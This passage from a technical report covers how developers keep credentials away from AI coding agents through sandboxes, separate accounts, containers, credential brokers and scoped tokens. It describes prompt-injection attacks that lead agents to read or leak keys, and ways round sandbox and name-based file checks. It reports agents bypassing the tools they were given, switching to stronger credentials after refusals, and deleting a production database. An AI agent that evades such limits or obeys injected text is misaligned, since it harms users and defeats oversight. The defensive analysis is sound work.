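The main weakness was that the managers couldn't distinguish, or didn't check, whether a key press came from the keyboard or from another program. A program could therefore answer their prompts without the user doing anything, so the fourth premise still held even though the managers appeared to ask for consent. The researchers' application could answer the prompt that 1Password shows before its command-line tool can open the vault. It could then get the account's master password and secret key, which together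 let an attacker open the vault on another device. If users had saved their computer's password in 1Password, the application could also get that and gain administrator rights.

On macOS, 1Password had done more than the others. Before filling in a password automatically, it checked the receiving program's code signature and whether the developer was the expected one. But the attack used a second feature, meant for searching the vault quickly, that skipped these checks. Keeper relied on a program's display name, which any developer can choose. On Windows, even 1Password didn't check which program was receiving the password, which Infantino and colleagues attribute mainly to Windows lacking suitable checks.

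KeePassXC on Windows asked for confirmation by default, but it stored that preference in an ordinary settings file that other programs under the account could change. An attacker could therefore turn off the confirmation by editing the file, without having to imitate a person.

Despite these results, password managers still offer more protection than `.env` files. Malware that searches the disk for keys finds nothing readable in a vault, and the attack needed an unlocked manager and software written for the attack. The tested versions are more than a year old, so vendors have had time to respond. Keeper and MacPass were working on fixes when the paper appeared. The researchers built prototypes for macOS and Windows that detect simulated key presses, and suggested that a manager could respond by locking the vault and asking for a fingerprint or password.

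Two other mechanisms weren't vulnerable to this attack. Apple's keychain has no comparable feature for filling in passwords in desktop apps, and generally shows a system prompt that the attack didn't cover. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key that signs a challenge from the website, never put a reusable secret into a form. The researchers didn't test either one fully, so the evidence here is weaker than for passwords.

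### What the makers of platforms promise

Microsoft's list of security boundaries for Windows shows which separations a user can rely on. It includes a boundary between users, which means one user must not be able to access another's data without authorization. It also includes a boundary between processes, but only against an "unauthorized" process. Windows generally permits programs that the same user starts at the same level to run code inside one another, so this doesn't breach the boundary. That is why the Edge team can say that ordinary programs may do it.

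Windows has features that distinguish more finely between programs. Controlled Folder Access protects chosen folders from programs that may be malicious, and Protected Process Light shields certain processes from ordinary ones. Microsoft classes both as defence in depth, which means they may help, but Microsoft doesn't by default issue a security update when someone finds a way around them. The Edge team similarly describes the encryption of saved passwords as a deterrent rather than a hard boundary.

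Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says in its *Chrome Security FAQ* that there is "no way for Chrome (or any application) to defend" against someone who can run software with the privileges of the user's account. Such an attacker can replace programs, change settings and read all of the user's data. Chromium applies the same reasoning to malware that arrived over the internet, because the malware can also do anything the user can.

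1Password reached a similar conclusion about the link between its desktop app and its browser extension. A security team at the trading company Robinhood had shown that malware could impersonate the browser. 1Password's *DEF CON 2024 Disclosure* says the desktop app can't detect whether malware controls the connected browser, and calls this "a local threat that we cannot do anything about today." The company let Mac users turn the connection off and added protection against tampering with that setting, but couldn't yet offer the same on Windows or Linux. 1Password gave Infantino and colleagues a similar answer, saying the platform limits the defences it can use.

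These statements partly serve the companies' own interests, because a company that declares an attack out of scope doesn't have to fix it or pay the person who reports it. But the statements also closely match the technical evidence, and Google's experience with cookies suggests that the companies aren't simply refusing to try. Chromium says that nothing Chrome does could provide a "serious guarantee", which doesn't rule out measures that make theft slower or easier to notice.

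One objection is that the makers treat access to a machine as all or nothing. *User Profiles* (2025) notes that browser makers traditionally considered an attacker with file system access too powerful to defend against. It argues that they should reconsider, partly because some browsers let websites read and write the user's files directly, so an attacker can have access to files without being able to run programs.

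The objection applies to agents as well. A prompt injection may control an agent that can read files but not run commands, or one that needs approval to run them. Such an attacker runs under the user's account but can't do everything the user can, so a check that wouldn't stop malware may stop this attacker. Chromium separates the two cases to some extent. It excludes malware under the user's account, but it may accept a report of a web page that makes Chrome's AI features take harmful actions or leak information.

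Microsoft has also begun to make promises about keys that hold even against administrators. In May 2026 it added a category for credentials to its list. One feature in that category uses virtualization, which runs part of Windows separately from the rest, to stop even an attacker with administrator rights from exporting a private key in plain text. Microsoft intends to issue updates if this protection fails. The promise covers copying the key, but not asking Windows to use it.

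### Agents that get around restrictions without an attacker

The argument applies regardless of why a process tries to get the credential. In March 2026, Daniele Polencic described agents that had no hostile instructions but bypassed the tools Polencic had provided because this let them finish their tasks. Polencic tried a series of protections on the local machine, but some failed and others made the work impossible. Polencic eventually moved the credentials to a remote service.

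One person's experience doesn't show how often agents do this, and the experiments described earlier found rates from almost zero to about a quarter, depending on the set-up. But it illustrates why a developer who doesn't expect an attack may still need to consider the same-account attacker, since an agent that keeps looking for another route after a refusal tests the same gaps that an attacker would. The protections that failed left the credential within the agent's reach, and the move to a remote service put it out of reach.

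### Three premises a defender can remove

A defender only has to make one premise false for a given credential. The second is mostly in the hands of Apple, Microsoft and the developers of Linux. A tool's developer can make good use of the distinctions they provide, but can't create new ones that the operating system doesn't enforce. The other three are open to the people who run agents:

- **The agent runs under the user's account.** The user can run it under another account or in a virtual machine, as long as nobody copies the credentials there too.
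- **The credential is reachable from that account.** The user can keep it in a separate service that acts on the agent's behalf, which prevents copying but still leaves the agent able to request whatever the service permits.
- **No step needs the person.** The user can require approval through something that software can't imitate, such as a fingerprint or a button on a separate device, though a person can still approve the wrong request.

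## Running the agent apart from the user's account

The first premise of the same-account argument is that the agent's processes have all of the user's permissions. A developer can make this false by running the agent in a sandbox within the user's account, under a separate account, in a container, or in a virtual machine. In each case, something other than the agent enforces the limit on the agent's permissions, so no text in the context window can lift it.

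| Separation | What applies the limit | What the agent can still read | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox within the account | The kernel, under a policy from the harness | Everything the policy doesn't deny, often most of the disk | The kernel, the policy, and the parts of the harness outside the sandbox |
| Separate account | The kernel's ordinary file permissions | Files open to every account, and anything copied to the new one | The kernel, and the permissions on the user's own files |
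| Container | The kernel, which gives the container its own files and processes | The container's files and any folder the user shares with it | The kernel, which the container shares with the host, and the container software |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the software that runs a second operating system | The machine's own disk and any shared folder | The hypervisor, and whatever connects the machine to its host |

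A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a sandbox, but one that shares the user's whole home folder exposes more credentials than a sandbox that blocks the folders containing them.

### A sandboxed command, step by step

Suppose the developer with the deploy token turns on Claude Code's sandbox on a Linux machine and lists `~/.deploy/token` as off limits. A prompt injection then gets the agent to run a Python script that opens the file. An ordinary deny rule on the file would not stop this script.

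1. Claude Code turns its settings into a list of limits. It doesn't have to work out what the script does.
2. It starts the shell through bubblewrap, a tool that builds sandboxes without administrator rights. Bubblewrap has the kernel give the shell its own view of the file system, in which most of the disk is read-only and something else covers the token file. The shell also has no direct connection to the network.
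3. The shell starts Python, which inherits the same view. Neither process can leave the view or remove the cover.
4. The script asks the kernel to open `~/.deploy/token`. The kernel looks up the path in the script's view and never reaches the token.

Linux has another mechanism, Landlock, that restricts access without giving a program a separate view of the filesystem. The program specifies which folders it needs, and the kernel blocks it and its descendant processes from accessing everything else. These processes can add restrictions later but can't remove any. Codex uses bubblewrap by default and Landlock on some systems where bubblewrap can't work.

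On a Mac, the harness writes the limits as a profile for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, and starts the shell under that profile. Every process started from the shell inherits the profile. When the script tries to open the token file, the kernel checks the path against the profile and returns the error "Operation not permitted". Apple has deprecated the command that applies these profiles, but agent sandboxes on the Mac still depend on it.

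An agent could also try to change the policy before its next command. Anthropic therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to the files Claude Code loads its settings, hooks and add-ons from, and no allow rule can override this block.

### Claude Code's defaults for credentials

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can write only to the working folder and a few other places, but they can read almost the whole disk. Anthropic warns that the default read setting "still allows reading credential files".

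When Anthropic announced the sandbox in 2025, it wrote that a compromised Claude Code could no longer steal the user's SSH keys. Under the current defaults, a command can read those keys, so preventing theft depends on the network limits. These limits send the command's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays it and normally allows only approved sites. They help prevent theft, but they don't stop a command from printing a key into the context window. The proxy also filters connections by site name, so approving a broad site such as `github.com` can give a thief a way to send data out.

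The setting `sandbox.credentials` closes the gap for credentials the user lists. Each entry names a file or an environment variable and has one of two modes:

- **`deny`** blocks sandboxed commands from reading the file, or removes the variable before each command starts. Any settings file that Claude Code loads can add such an entry, and none can cancel an entry from another.
- **`mask`** gives the command a placeholder, and the proxy puts in the real value when a request goes to an approved site. This requires an experimental feature that lets the proxy open encrypted connections. On a Mac, masking works only for variables, and Claude Code blocks a masked file instead.

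Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so a user who lists `~/.aws/credentials` but forgets `~/.npmrc` protects only the first. Masking part of a file also relies on the user, who supplies a pattern to locate the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the file readable by default. A broader setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files. This is safer for someone who doesn't know where all their credentials are, but it does not hide a `.env` file in the project.

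Whatever the list contains, the built-in file tools, hooks and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run outside the sandbox. The file tools still need a `Read` deny rule, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may propose running it again without the sandbox. That second run needs no approval in the mode that bypasses permissions, and in other modes a matching allow rule can approve it. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has configured it to exit.

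A developer can turn off the unsandboxed retry with `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`, and an organization can impose this setting on everyone. Since November 9, according to Anthropic (2026), mods that Claude writes turn on without a confirmation prompt in the automatic and bypass modes, even where an organization has turned off the retry. A process that a mod starts runs outside the sandbox, so an organization that relies on the sandbox should also decide whether to allow those two modes.

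### Codex's sandbox and environment filter

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands on the user's machine in a sandbox that blocks network access and allows writing only to the current project and temporary folders. Blocking the network prevents a hijacked command from sending a key straight to an attacker, but restricting where the command can write doesn't stop it from reading the key.

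Permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026, let a developer limit which files Codex can read. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that denies access to the whole disk, then allows the project and the system files that common tools need. A profile can also deny access to every file whose name matches a pattern, such as `**/*.env`. That pattern covers `.env` and `production.env` but not `.env.local`, a name many web projects use. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to set how many folders deep it searches. A file below that depth, or one that appears later, may stay readable.

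If the operating system can't apply a profile, Codex does not run the command. This is a better default than Claude Code's, because a user may not notice that a sandbox has failed to start.

Codex handles environment variables separately. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows that commands inherit all the user's variables except those whose names contain "KEY", "SECRET" or "TOKEN". Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, this removes `STRIPE_KEY` without any work by the user. But it leaves `PGPASSWORD`, which contains a password, and `DATABASE_URL`, which often does. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* suggests passing no variables, or only a core set, and then adding what the task needs. That is more reliable than guessing from names which variables are secret, but the developer has to find out what each tool requires.

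Codex saves a snapshot of the user's shell to speed up repeated commands, which may undo some of this protection. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists the feature as on by default. In *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, Vaughan (2026) reported in July that the snapshot was a plaintext file in Codex's own folder and included every exported variable except the two that record the current and previous folders. If so, a command able to read that folder could recover the keys that the filter had removed. This is a single account on a personal blog, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since. Users with keys in their shell can turn snapshots off.

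Codex also stores its own login in a file unless the user chooses the system keychain, so a profile that hides the project's secrets should hide this file too.

### Separate accounts and Windows

Running an agent under another account needs no special software. The developer creates the account, gives it a copy of the project and starts the agent there. The kernel then stops the agent from opening files that only the developer has permission to read. Some files, possibly including a `.env` file, may still be readable by every account, since many programs create files that way. The new account also starts without the developer's tools and settings, and copying the whole home folder to supply them copies the credentials too.

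On Windows, Codex's "elevated" sandbox can set up dedicated accounts with fewer privileges and run commands under them. It also adds file permissions and firewall rules. Since Microsoft treats separate users as a security boundary, this is an improvement over hiding files within an account. The fallback "unelevated" mode isolates the network less well and can't apply every combination of file rules.

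Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows and runs commands there with the user's full access. Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows and supports the bubblewrap sandbox. Windows support depends heavily on the harness. In both Claude Code and Codex, isolating the commands leaves other parts of the agent unrestricted. Codex's profiles, for example, don't govern MCP servers or its control of a browser.

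### Containers, virtual machines and Terok

A container holds a program together with the files it needs. The program can access those files instead of the user's, but it shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let an attacker escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the attacker would have to get through the hypervisor as well. Micro-VMs are small virtual machines that start fast enough to use for a single task.

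Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer built Terok, an open-source environment that runs agents apart from the user's account. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026), they argue that an agent is most useful when it can install software, run tests and correct its own mistakes without asking at each step. They would rather restrict what surrounds the agent than what it does. They treat the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it writes as untrusted, and trust the host, its kernel and the isolation software.

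They first assumed that a container would be enough, but soon added three more safeguards:

- Each task runs in its own container, or experimentally in a micro-VM. The container software needs no administrator rights, so an attacker who broke out would gain only the user's permissions. Those are still enough to read the user's credentials.
- A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless they are on a list or the user approves them.
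- The agent works on a separate copy of the project's repository. The user decides which changes go on to the real one.
- A vault outside the container holds the credentials and adds them to the agent's requests on the way out.

The vault is needed to protect the key that the agent uses to reach its model. A program inside the container normally needs this key, but a hijacked agent could send it to an attacker. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that the key must not be available anywhere the agent can move freely, including inside a container or virtual machine. Docker applies the same idea in its product, which runs agents in micro-VMs. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the user of a supported agent signs in on the host, and the login token never enters the sandbox.

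The separate repository addresses the risk that arises when the agent's work leaves the container. A build script that an agent wrote in isolation runs with the user's full permissions once the user builds the project on the laptop. OpenAI warns of this risk for scripts, build steps and shell start-up files. Reviewing the changes before using them helps, though Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this is far from trivial, especially if the agent is hiding something. They describe how Terok works but report no tests of it against attacks, so the case for it rests on its design.

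Hosting an agent can make the separation simpler because the agent starts on a machine with nothing of the user's on it. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the project, for example to download private packages, and removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic designed the web version of Claude Code to keep Git credentials and signing keys out of the agent's sandbox.

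### Names and objects

Most file rules identify files by name, such as "do not read `.env`", but the kernel opens the file itself, which can have several names. A symbolic link called `config.txt` can point to `.env`, and a hard link gives the file a second, equivalent name. On a Mac, whose file system usually ignores case, `.ENV` also opens the same file. A check that compares names can therefore approve a request that opens a forbidden file.

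Following symbolic links before checking a path solves part of the problem. Seatbelt does this, so a symbolic link to `.env` doesn't evade a rule on `.env`, but a hard link does. If there is a gap between the check and the opening of the file, another program can also replace a folder in the path with a link, so that the approved path leads to a different location.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, proposes that a system should authorize the object it will use, then use only that object. Commey built a prototype for macOS, named Zero-Trust Agent Cells, in which a kernel sandbox keeps the agent from opening project files, using the network or starting programs. It has to send each request to a broker outside the sandbox. For a request to read a file, the broker does the following:

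1. It follows any links to find the real file and records the file's identity number, which stays the same whatever name led to it.
2. It applies the rules to the real file. Reading a likely credential requires a person's approval, and the person sees "read .env" even if the agent asked for `config.txt`.
3. It opens the file one folder at a time, refusing any link on the way, and checks that the identity number matches the one it recorded.

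When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in a second sandbox generated from the same rules.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks on this system and on simpler ones. The attacks were attempts to read protected files, run forbidden code, send out secrets or misuse approvals, and Commey checked whether each one succeeded. In a separate test, each system had to complete seven ordinary programming workflows.

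| System | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for a reviewer | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 74 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| The broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 4 of 7 |
| The full system | 2 | 14 | 4 of 7 |

The command sandbox looks worse here than it would in many real set-ups. Commey modeled it on current products but let programs read the whole disk, so a user who had denied access to their credential files should be better protected. Of the 56 attacks that succeeded against it, 21 impersonated another agent, misused approvals, or came from the agent process itself, which the sandbox didn't cover. It let through 19 of the 36 attacks in the two categories closest to stealing or changing local files, which were file access and running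 programs.

The full system's advantage comes from its sandboxes as well as from checking objects. Without the sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks that avoided the broker succeeded, which is consistent with Anderson's requirement that programs be unable to bypass the monitor. When Commey removed the file rules from the sandbox around programs, seven more attacks succeeded. Several of them read secrets inside the project, which neither limiting programs to the project folder nor hiding the home folder would prevent.

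Commey also found eight flaws in the prototype while building it, seven of which were confusions between names and objects. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link. A script then pointed the link at `.env`, and the broker still accepted the approval. Commey fixed all eight flaws before the final test, but had made this mistake seven times while designing specifically against it, which suggests that ordinary harnesses contain more of these flaws. Security researchers have found flaws in the sandboxes of several shipping products.

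The results come from one small Python project on one kind of computer, with no real agent connected. A Linux version would need more work, because Landlock can't allow a folder while excluding particular files inside it.

### Credentials and services that come with the agent

Running an agent in a container protects only the files and credentials that aren't shared with the container. A developer who wants the agent to publish a site may share `~/.aws`, and the agent can then do anything in the cloud that those credentials permit. The laptop's other files are safer, but the production database may be no safer than before. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login.

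Credentials can also enter a sandbox through the project folder. The token that Cursor's agent used to delete PocketOS's database was in that folder, the one place every sandbox has to leave open. Removing the token or blocking the connection to the hosting company would have prevented the deletion, but hiding the home folder wouldn't have.

Developers usually control containers on their machines through a local channel called the Docker socket. Anthropic warns that opening this channel to a sandboxed command effectively gives the command access to the whole host system, because it can use Docker to start a new container with the user's files inside.

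A sandbox also doesn't protect services that the user has connected to the agent. An agent in a virtual machine can still send mail if the user has connected a mail account, and a prompt injection can exploit that access. The two attacks that succeeded against Commey's full system also used access the agent was allowed to have. The agent was allowed to read a key and contact a certain server, and it sent the key there in disguised form. Commey's filter looked only for keys in their usual format, so it missed both attacks. A developer can avoid this by not giving one agent both the secret and a way to send it out, though many useful tasks need both.

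Isolation is still useful because it keeps the agent from accessing credentials a task doesn't need, which on most developers' machines is nearly all of them. The credentials the task does need require a different control, such as narrower permissions or a proxy that uses the credential on the agent's behalf.

### When isolation stops the work

Commey's system completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 workflows. The failures involved things developers do every day: starting other programs, creating a virtual environment (a folder with a project's own copy of Python) and using a common shortcut for saving changes in Git. Speed was a much smaller problem, since the broker added about 4 milliseconds to a request that did no other work.

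Ordinary sandboxes break tools as well. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect. On a Mac, Git over SSH doesn't work either, and the command-line tools for GitHub, Google's cloud and Terraform, which sets up cloud servers, may fail. Anthropic's usual remedy is to exclude the affected tool from the sandbox, so the tool runs with the user's full access and stored credentials.

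Excluding tools from the sandbox seriously weakens credential protection, because the excluded tools often hold the most powerful credentials. A developer who excludes `gh *` and `terraform *` to get work done still sandboxes the test suite, but not the commands that can change production servers. Narrower exclusions help because, for example, excluding only `gh pr view *` lets the agent read a proposed change outside the sandbox while other GitHub commands stay inside it.

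Vyskočil and colleagues would answer that the developer has put the barrier in the wrong place. An agent in its own container can start programs and install packages freely, so fewer tasks require an exception. This works well for writing and testing code, but deployment still needs a credential from outside. A developer who copies the production key into the container gives up much of the protection it provided.

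## Letting an agent use a credential it does not hold

An agent in a container can publish a site without holding the production key if a program outside the container adds the key to the agent's requests. This program is a credential broker, a separate service that holds a credential and either uses it on the agent's behalf or issues the agent a more limited one.

Brokers are not yet the usual arrangement. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables.

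### One request through a proxy

Docker's product for running agents in micro-VMs includes a proxy that acts as a broker. Suppose the developer has moved the deploy token from `~/.deploy/token` into a store on the host and runs the agent in a micro-VM. When the agent runs `deploy publish`, the request goes through these steps:

1. `deploy` looks for its token and finds a placeholder, `proxy-managed`. It puts the placeholder in the authorization header, the part of a web request that carries the credential, and sends the request to the hosting company.
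2. The request passes through the proxy, which runs on the host, outside the micro-VM. The proxy checks whether the destination matches a service for which the developer has stored a credential.
3. Some brokers also check the operation. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* describes one that matches requests by path and method, so a developer could allow uploading a new version of the site and block deleting it.
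4. The proxy looks up the real token on the host, writes it over the placeholder and forwards the request.
5. The hosting company's server checks the token and replies. The proxy passes the reply back, and `deploy` prints the site's address.

If a prompt injection gets the agent to send its "token" to an attacker's server, the attacker receives only the placeholder, because the proxy adds the real value only to requests for the configured service. The reply in step 5 can still leak the real token, since some services repeat a request's headers in their replies. Varlock's broker therefore searches replies for the secrets it has added and removes them.

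Web traffic is normally encrypted between the program and the server, so the proxy has to decrypt a request before it can replace the placeholder. According to Anthropic, this requires installing the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust it. Some programs ignore proxy settings and either fail to connect or send the placeholder to the server, which rejects it. In both cases the tool fails without exposing the credential.

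A developer can avoid decrypting traffic by giving the agent a custom tool. The agent asks the tool to push some code, for example, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) apply the same idea to SSH. A local broker carries out permitted actions on the remote computer for the agent. They built a prototype and set out a plan for testing it against prompt injection.

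Some products that "inject" credentials still expose them to the agent. NVIDIA uses a router outside its sandbox to add the model provider's key, so the agent never receives it. But NVIDIA's gateway puts other credentials inside the sandbox, where the agent may be able to print them. Varlock's *AI Tools* describes a command that passes secrets to an agent as environment variables, which keeps them off the disk but still gives them to the agent.

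There is some evidence that a proxy can keep a credential hidden. In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox of the broker their company sells, and all came out as expected. A request to GitHub succeeded although the program making it had no token. They found no credential in the environment variables or in 12 common file locations, and three websites that echo a caller's headers received no token. However, the test was small and left out redirects, in which a server sends the caller to a different address. The broker also put a key in the header of one connection when the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the connection failed and the agent couldn't do its work.

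### Stealing a credential and misusing it

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extraction, the theft of a credential, from misuse, in which an attacker gets the service to do something the user didn't authorize.

A broker prevents most token extraction because the agent never has the token. It can't prevent misuse in general, because a hijacked agent's request to delete the site may look exactly like a legitimate one. The request comes from the usual sandbox and goes to the right server, so the broker adds the token. Security researchers call such a broker a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

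*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare agents that keeps credentials in a second container beside each agent's. An attacker who takes over the agent gets "the proxy interface, not the raw credentials", and so loses access when someone stops the agent. The proxy also limits the destination, rate and size of requests, which would slow bulk copying. Within those limits, the attacker can do whatever the credentials permit.

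Kenney and colleagues scored several threats with and without a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The broker lowered the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowered the score for a connection with more permissions than it needs only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a token doesn't reduce what it permits.

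Checking the destination doesn't help much with a site as broad as `github.com`, either. A hijacked agent whose token can write to every repository could copy private code into a public repository.

A broker can fail to prevent theft if the service issues credentials on request. If the deploy token can create further tokens, a hijacked agent can request one, and the server's reply will contain it. A filter that looks for the original token will miss the new one. The developer has to block requests for new tokens at the broker or use a token that can't create others.

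### Narrower and shorter credentials

A scoped credential permits only certain actions, often for a short time. The service's own server enforces these limits, so scoping complements a broker, which hides a credential from the agent but doesn't reduce what the credential permits.

Programs can get a narrower token through a standard procedure called token exchange. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it for OAuth, the system that many services use to issue access tokens. A program sends the developer's token to the server that issues tokens, requests specific permissions, and may include a second token that identifies the agent. The server checks the request against its policy and returns a new token, which can permit less and expire sooner than the original.

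The new token can be used for impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the request looks to the service as if it came from the developer. In delegation, the token also has a field named `act` that identifies the agent, so the service's records can show that the agent acted for the developer. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent such relationships across different kinds of token, and proposes one.

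Token exchange doesn't cancel the developer's original token, and the program that performs the exchange has to hold it. If that program keeps the original token in a file the agent can read, the agent can use that token instead of the narrower one. A broker outside the agent's account should therefore perform the exchange.

The difference between a 90-day administrator token for a database and a 15-minute read-only token shows how much scope and lifetime matter. This assumes that the service checks both limits and that nobody revokes either token.

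| What a thief can do with a copy | Administrator token, 90 days | Read-only token, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Yes, all of it | Yes, whatever the token covers |
| Change or delete data | Yes | No |
| Create new accounts or tokens | Usually | No |
| Use the copy for at most | 90 days, or 129,600 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Use it on average, if stolen at a random moment | 45 days | 7.5 minutes |
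| Use a copy found in a log the next day | Yes, unless it was about to expire | No |

The 90-day administrator token lasts 8,640 times as long as the other token. The difference matters most for the copies that agents leave in transcripts and logs, which are harmless once the token has expired. Sonar's median time for dealing with a publicly exposed secret is 94 days, so at that pace an administrator token would often work until it expired. A thief could also use the token to create an account that still works after the token expires.

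A short token lifetime protects much less against a fast attack. At 10 megabytes per second, a thief could copy 9 gigabytes in 15 minutes, enough to hold many companies' customer records. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database reportedly needed nine seconds, so a 15-minute administrator token would have given it plenty of time. A read-only token would have prevented the deletion even if it had been valid for years.

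Renewal also weakens the time limit. An agent that works for eight hours needs 32 consecutive 15-minute tokens, and a hijacked agent can keep reading for as long as the broker keeps issuing them. A stolen copy of a token stops working when it expires, but an attacker who stays in the session is limited mainly by the tokens' scope.

### Credentials issued for one session

Keycard sells a system that issues such credentials to coding agents. According to Keycard's *Govern a coding agent*, the developer signs in and starts the agent through Keycard's command-line tool. When the agent needs a database, Keycard gives it a short-lived credential, such as one for a read-only database user instead of the developer's own role. Keycard also records each credential it issues and whose session receives it. The agent holds this credential but need not have access to the more powerful one.

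Keycard warns that the local part is "a guardrail rather than a boundary". A developer can start the agent without Keycard, and Keycard doesn't isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. An agent can therefore still read a production password left in a `.env` file and use it without going through Keycard.

If a control has to withstand deliberate evasion, Keycard recommends putting the database behind something that accepts only Keycard's credentials, so that the agent gains nothing by skipping the local tool. Someone also has to create the narrower role for each system, and the permissions that role includes determine how much the agent's access shrinks.

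### Ceilings that depend on recognising an agent

Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, can limit an agent on its own servers. By default, an agent acting for a user has all of that user's privileges. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a ceiling that an administrator can set. The agent may do only what both the user's roles and the ceiling permit:

agent's privileges = user's privileges ∩ ceiling

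For example, a user may be able to write to both a production database and a test database. If the ceiling allows reading everywhere but writing only to the test database, the user's agent can read production data but not change it. The agent can't raise or remove the ceiling from within the session.

An administrator's ceiling applies only while Snowflake treats an agent as active. According to Snowflake's *Agent identity*, Snowflake determines this from how the session was opened and which authentication method it used. It doesn't read environment variables for this.

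| How the agent connects | Does Snowflake recognise an agent? |
|---|---|
| As one of Snowflake's own agents | Yes |
| Through an MCP server that Snowflake runs | Yes |
| Through an OAuth connection that an administrator has marked as agentic | Yes |
| With a token from an exchange that names an agent as the actor | Yes |
| Under an account of the type `SERVICE_AGENT` | Yes |
| With a person's own key pair or personal access token | No |

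An agent that uses a recognised route can't avoid the ceiling, but an agent on a developer's laptop may have other routes. If the developer's private key is in the home folder, the agent can connect with it as any script would, and Snowflake gives it the developer's full privileges. The ceiling is enforced once it applies, but its trigger is advisory for an agent that can reach the developer's ordinary credentials. An agent needn't be hostile to use them. In the experiments described earlier, some agents switched to a stronger credential after the service refused their own.

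Snowflake has a version of the ceiling that avoids this problem for a particular token. An application can attach the ceiling to the token during an exchange, and the ceiling then applies to every session opened with that token, whether or not Snowflake recognises that an agent is using it. The developer still has to prevent the agent from accessing other credentials.

The ceiling also has gaps that an administrator could easily miss. Some stored procedures, which are programs kept in the database, run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's. Snowflake warns that such a procedure can change tables even when the agent calling it is only allowed to read data. Blocking a role also doesn't remove privileges that the user's main role inherits from it. A policy set for one user completely replaces the company-wide policy, so if it doesn't mention agents, that user's agents have no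 ceiling.

zzooeeyy drafted separate login sessions for Shopify's command-line tool. Shopify's servers can check each session's token, but the local tool's method of choosing a session is much weaker because it relies on environment variables that the agent can change. An agent that clears them gets the `default` session, which the tool also uses when it detects no specific caller. Separate tokens would still let a user log out one agent without logging out everything else, but they would limit an agent only if its token also permitted less than the user's.

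### Permissions that change during a task

A 15-minute limit is a guess about how long an agent will need access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ties the limit to the work instead. Its system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools and follows a written contract for each task.

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to two files. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks that the contract allows this and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The model may remember the file's name, but a request with the old handle fails. The model can't affect when PORTICO cancels the handle by saying that it has or hasn't finished, because PORTICO relies on events it can observe, such as a test run that PORTICO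 itself started.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that never cancelled handles. In ten runs, the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask had ended. PORTICO refused the read every time, while the copy always allowed it. The comparison confirms that cancellation works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions or how much harm results.

PORTICO's restrictions reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. On a set of ordinary coding tasks, a fairly small model completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) under PORTICO and 180 (97%) under a fixed list of permitted tools. The success rate fell to 21% when PORTICO couldn't grant anything beyond the initial permissions, so temporary grants recovered most of the lost work. In a further test on real projects, the agent finished 31 of 42 tasks when PORTICO could cancel permissions and all 42 when it couldn't,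 partly because some contracts ended permissions too early.

Someone has to write PORTICO's contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a summary of recent email to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. The rules allow the agent to read email and, once it has looked up the account's name, to send messages only to that account.

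A separate program compares the rules logically to check whether each revision would allow anything new. Revisions that only narrow the rules take effect at once, and the others need approval. If a malicious email tricks the model into proposing a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox, that rule won't take effect unless it is approved.

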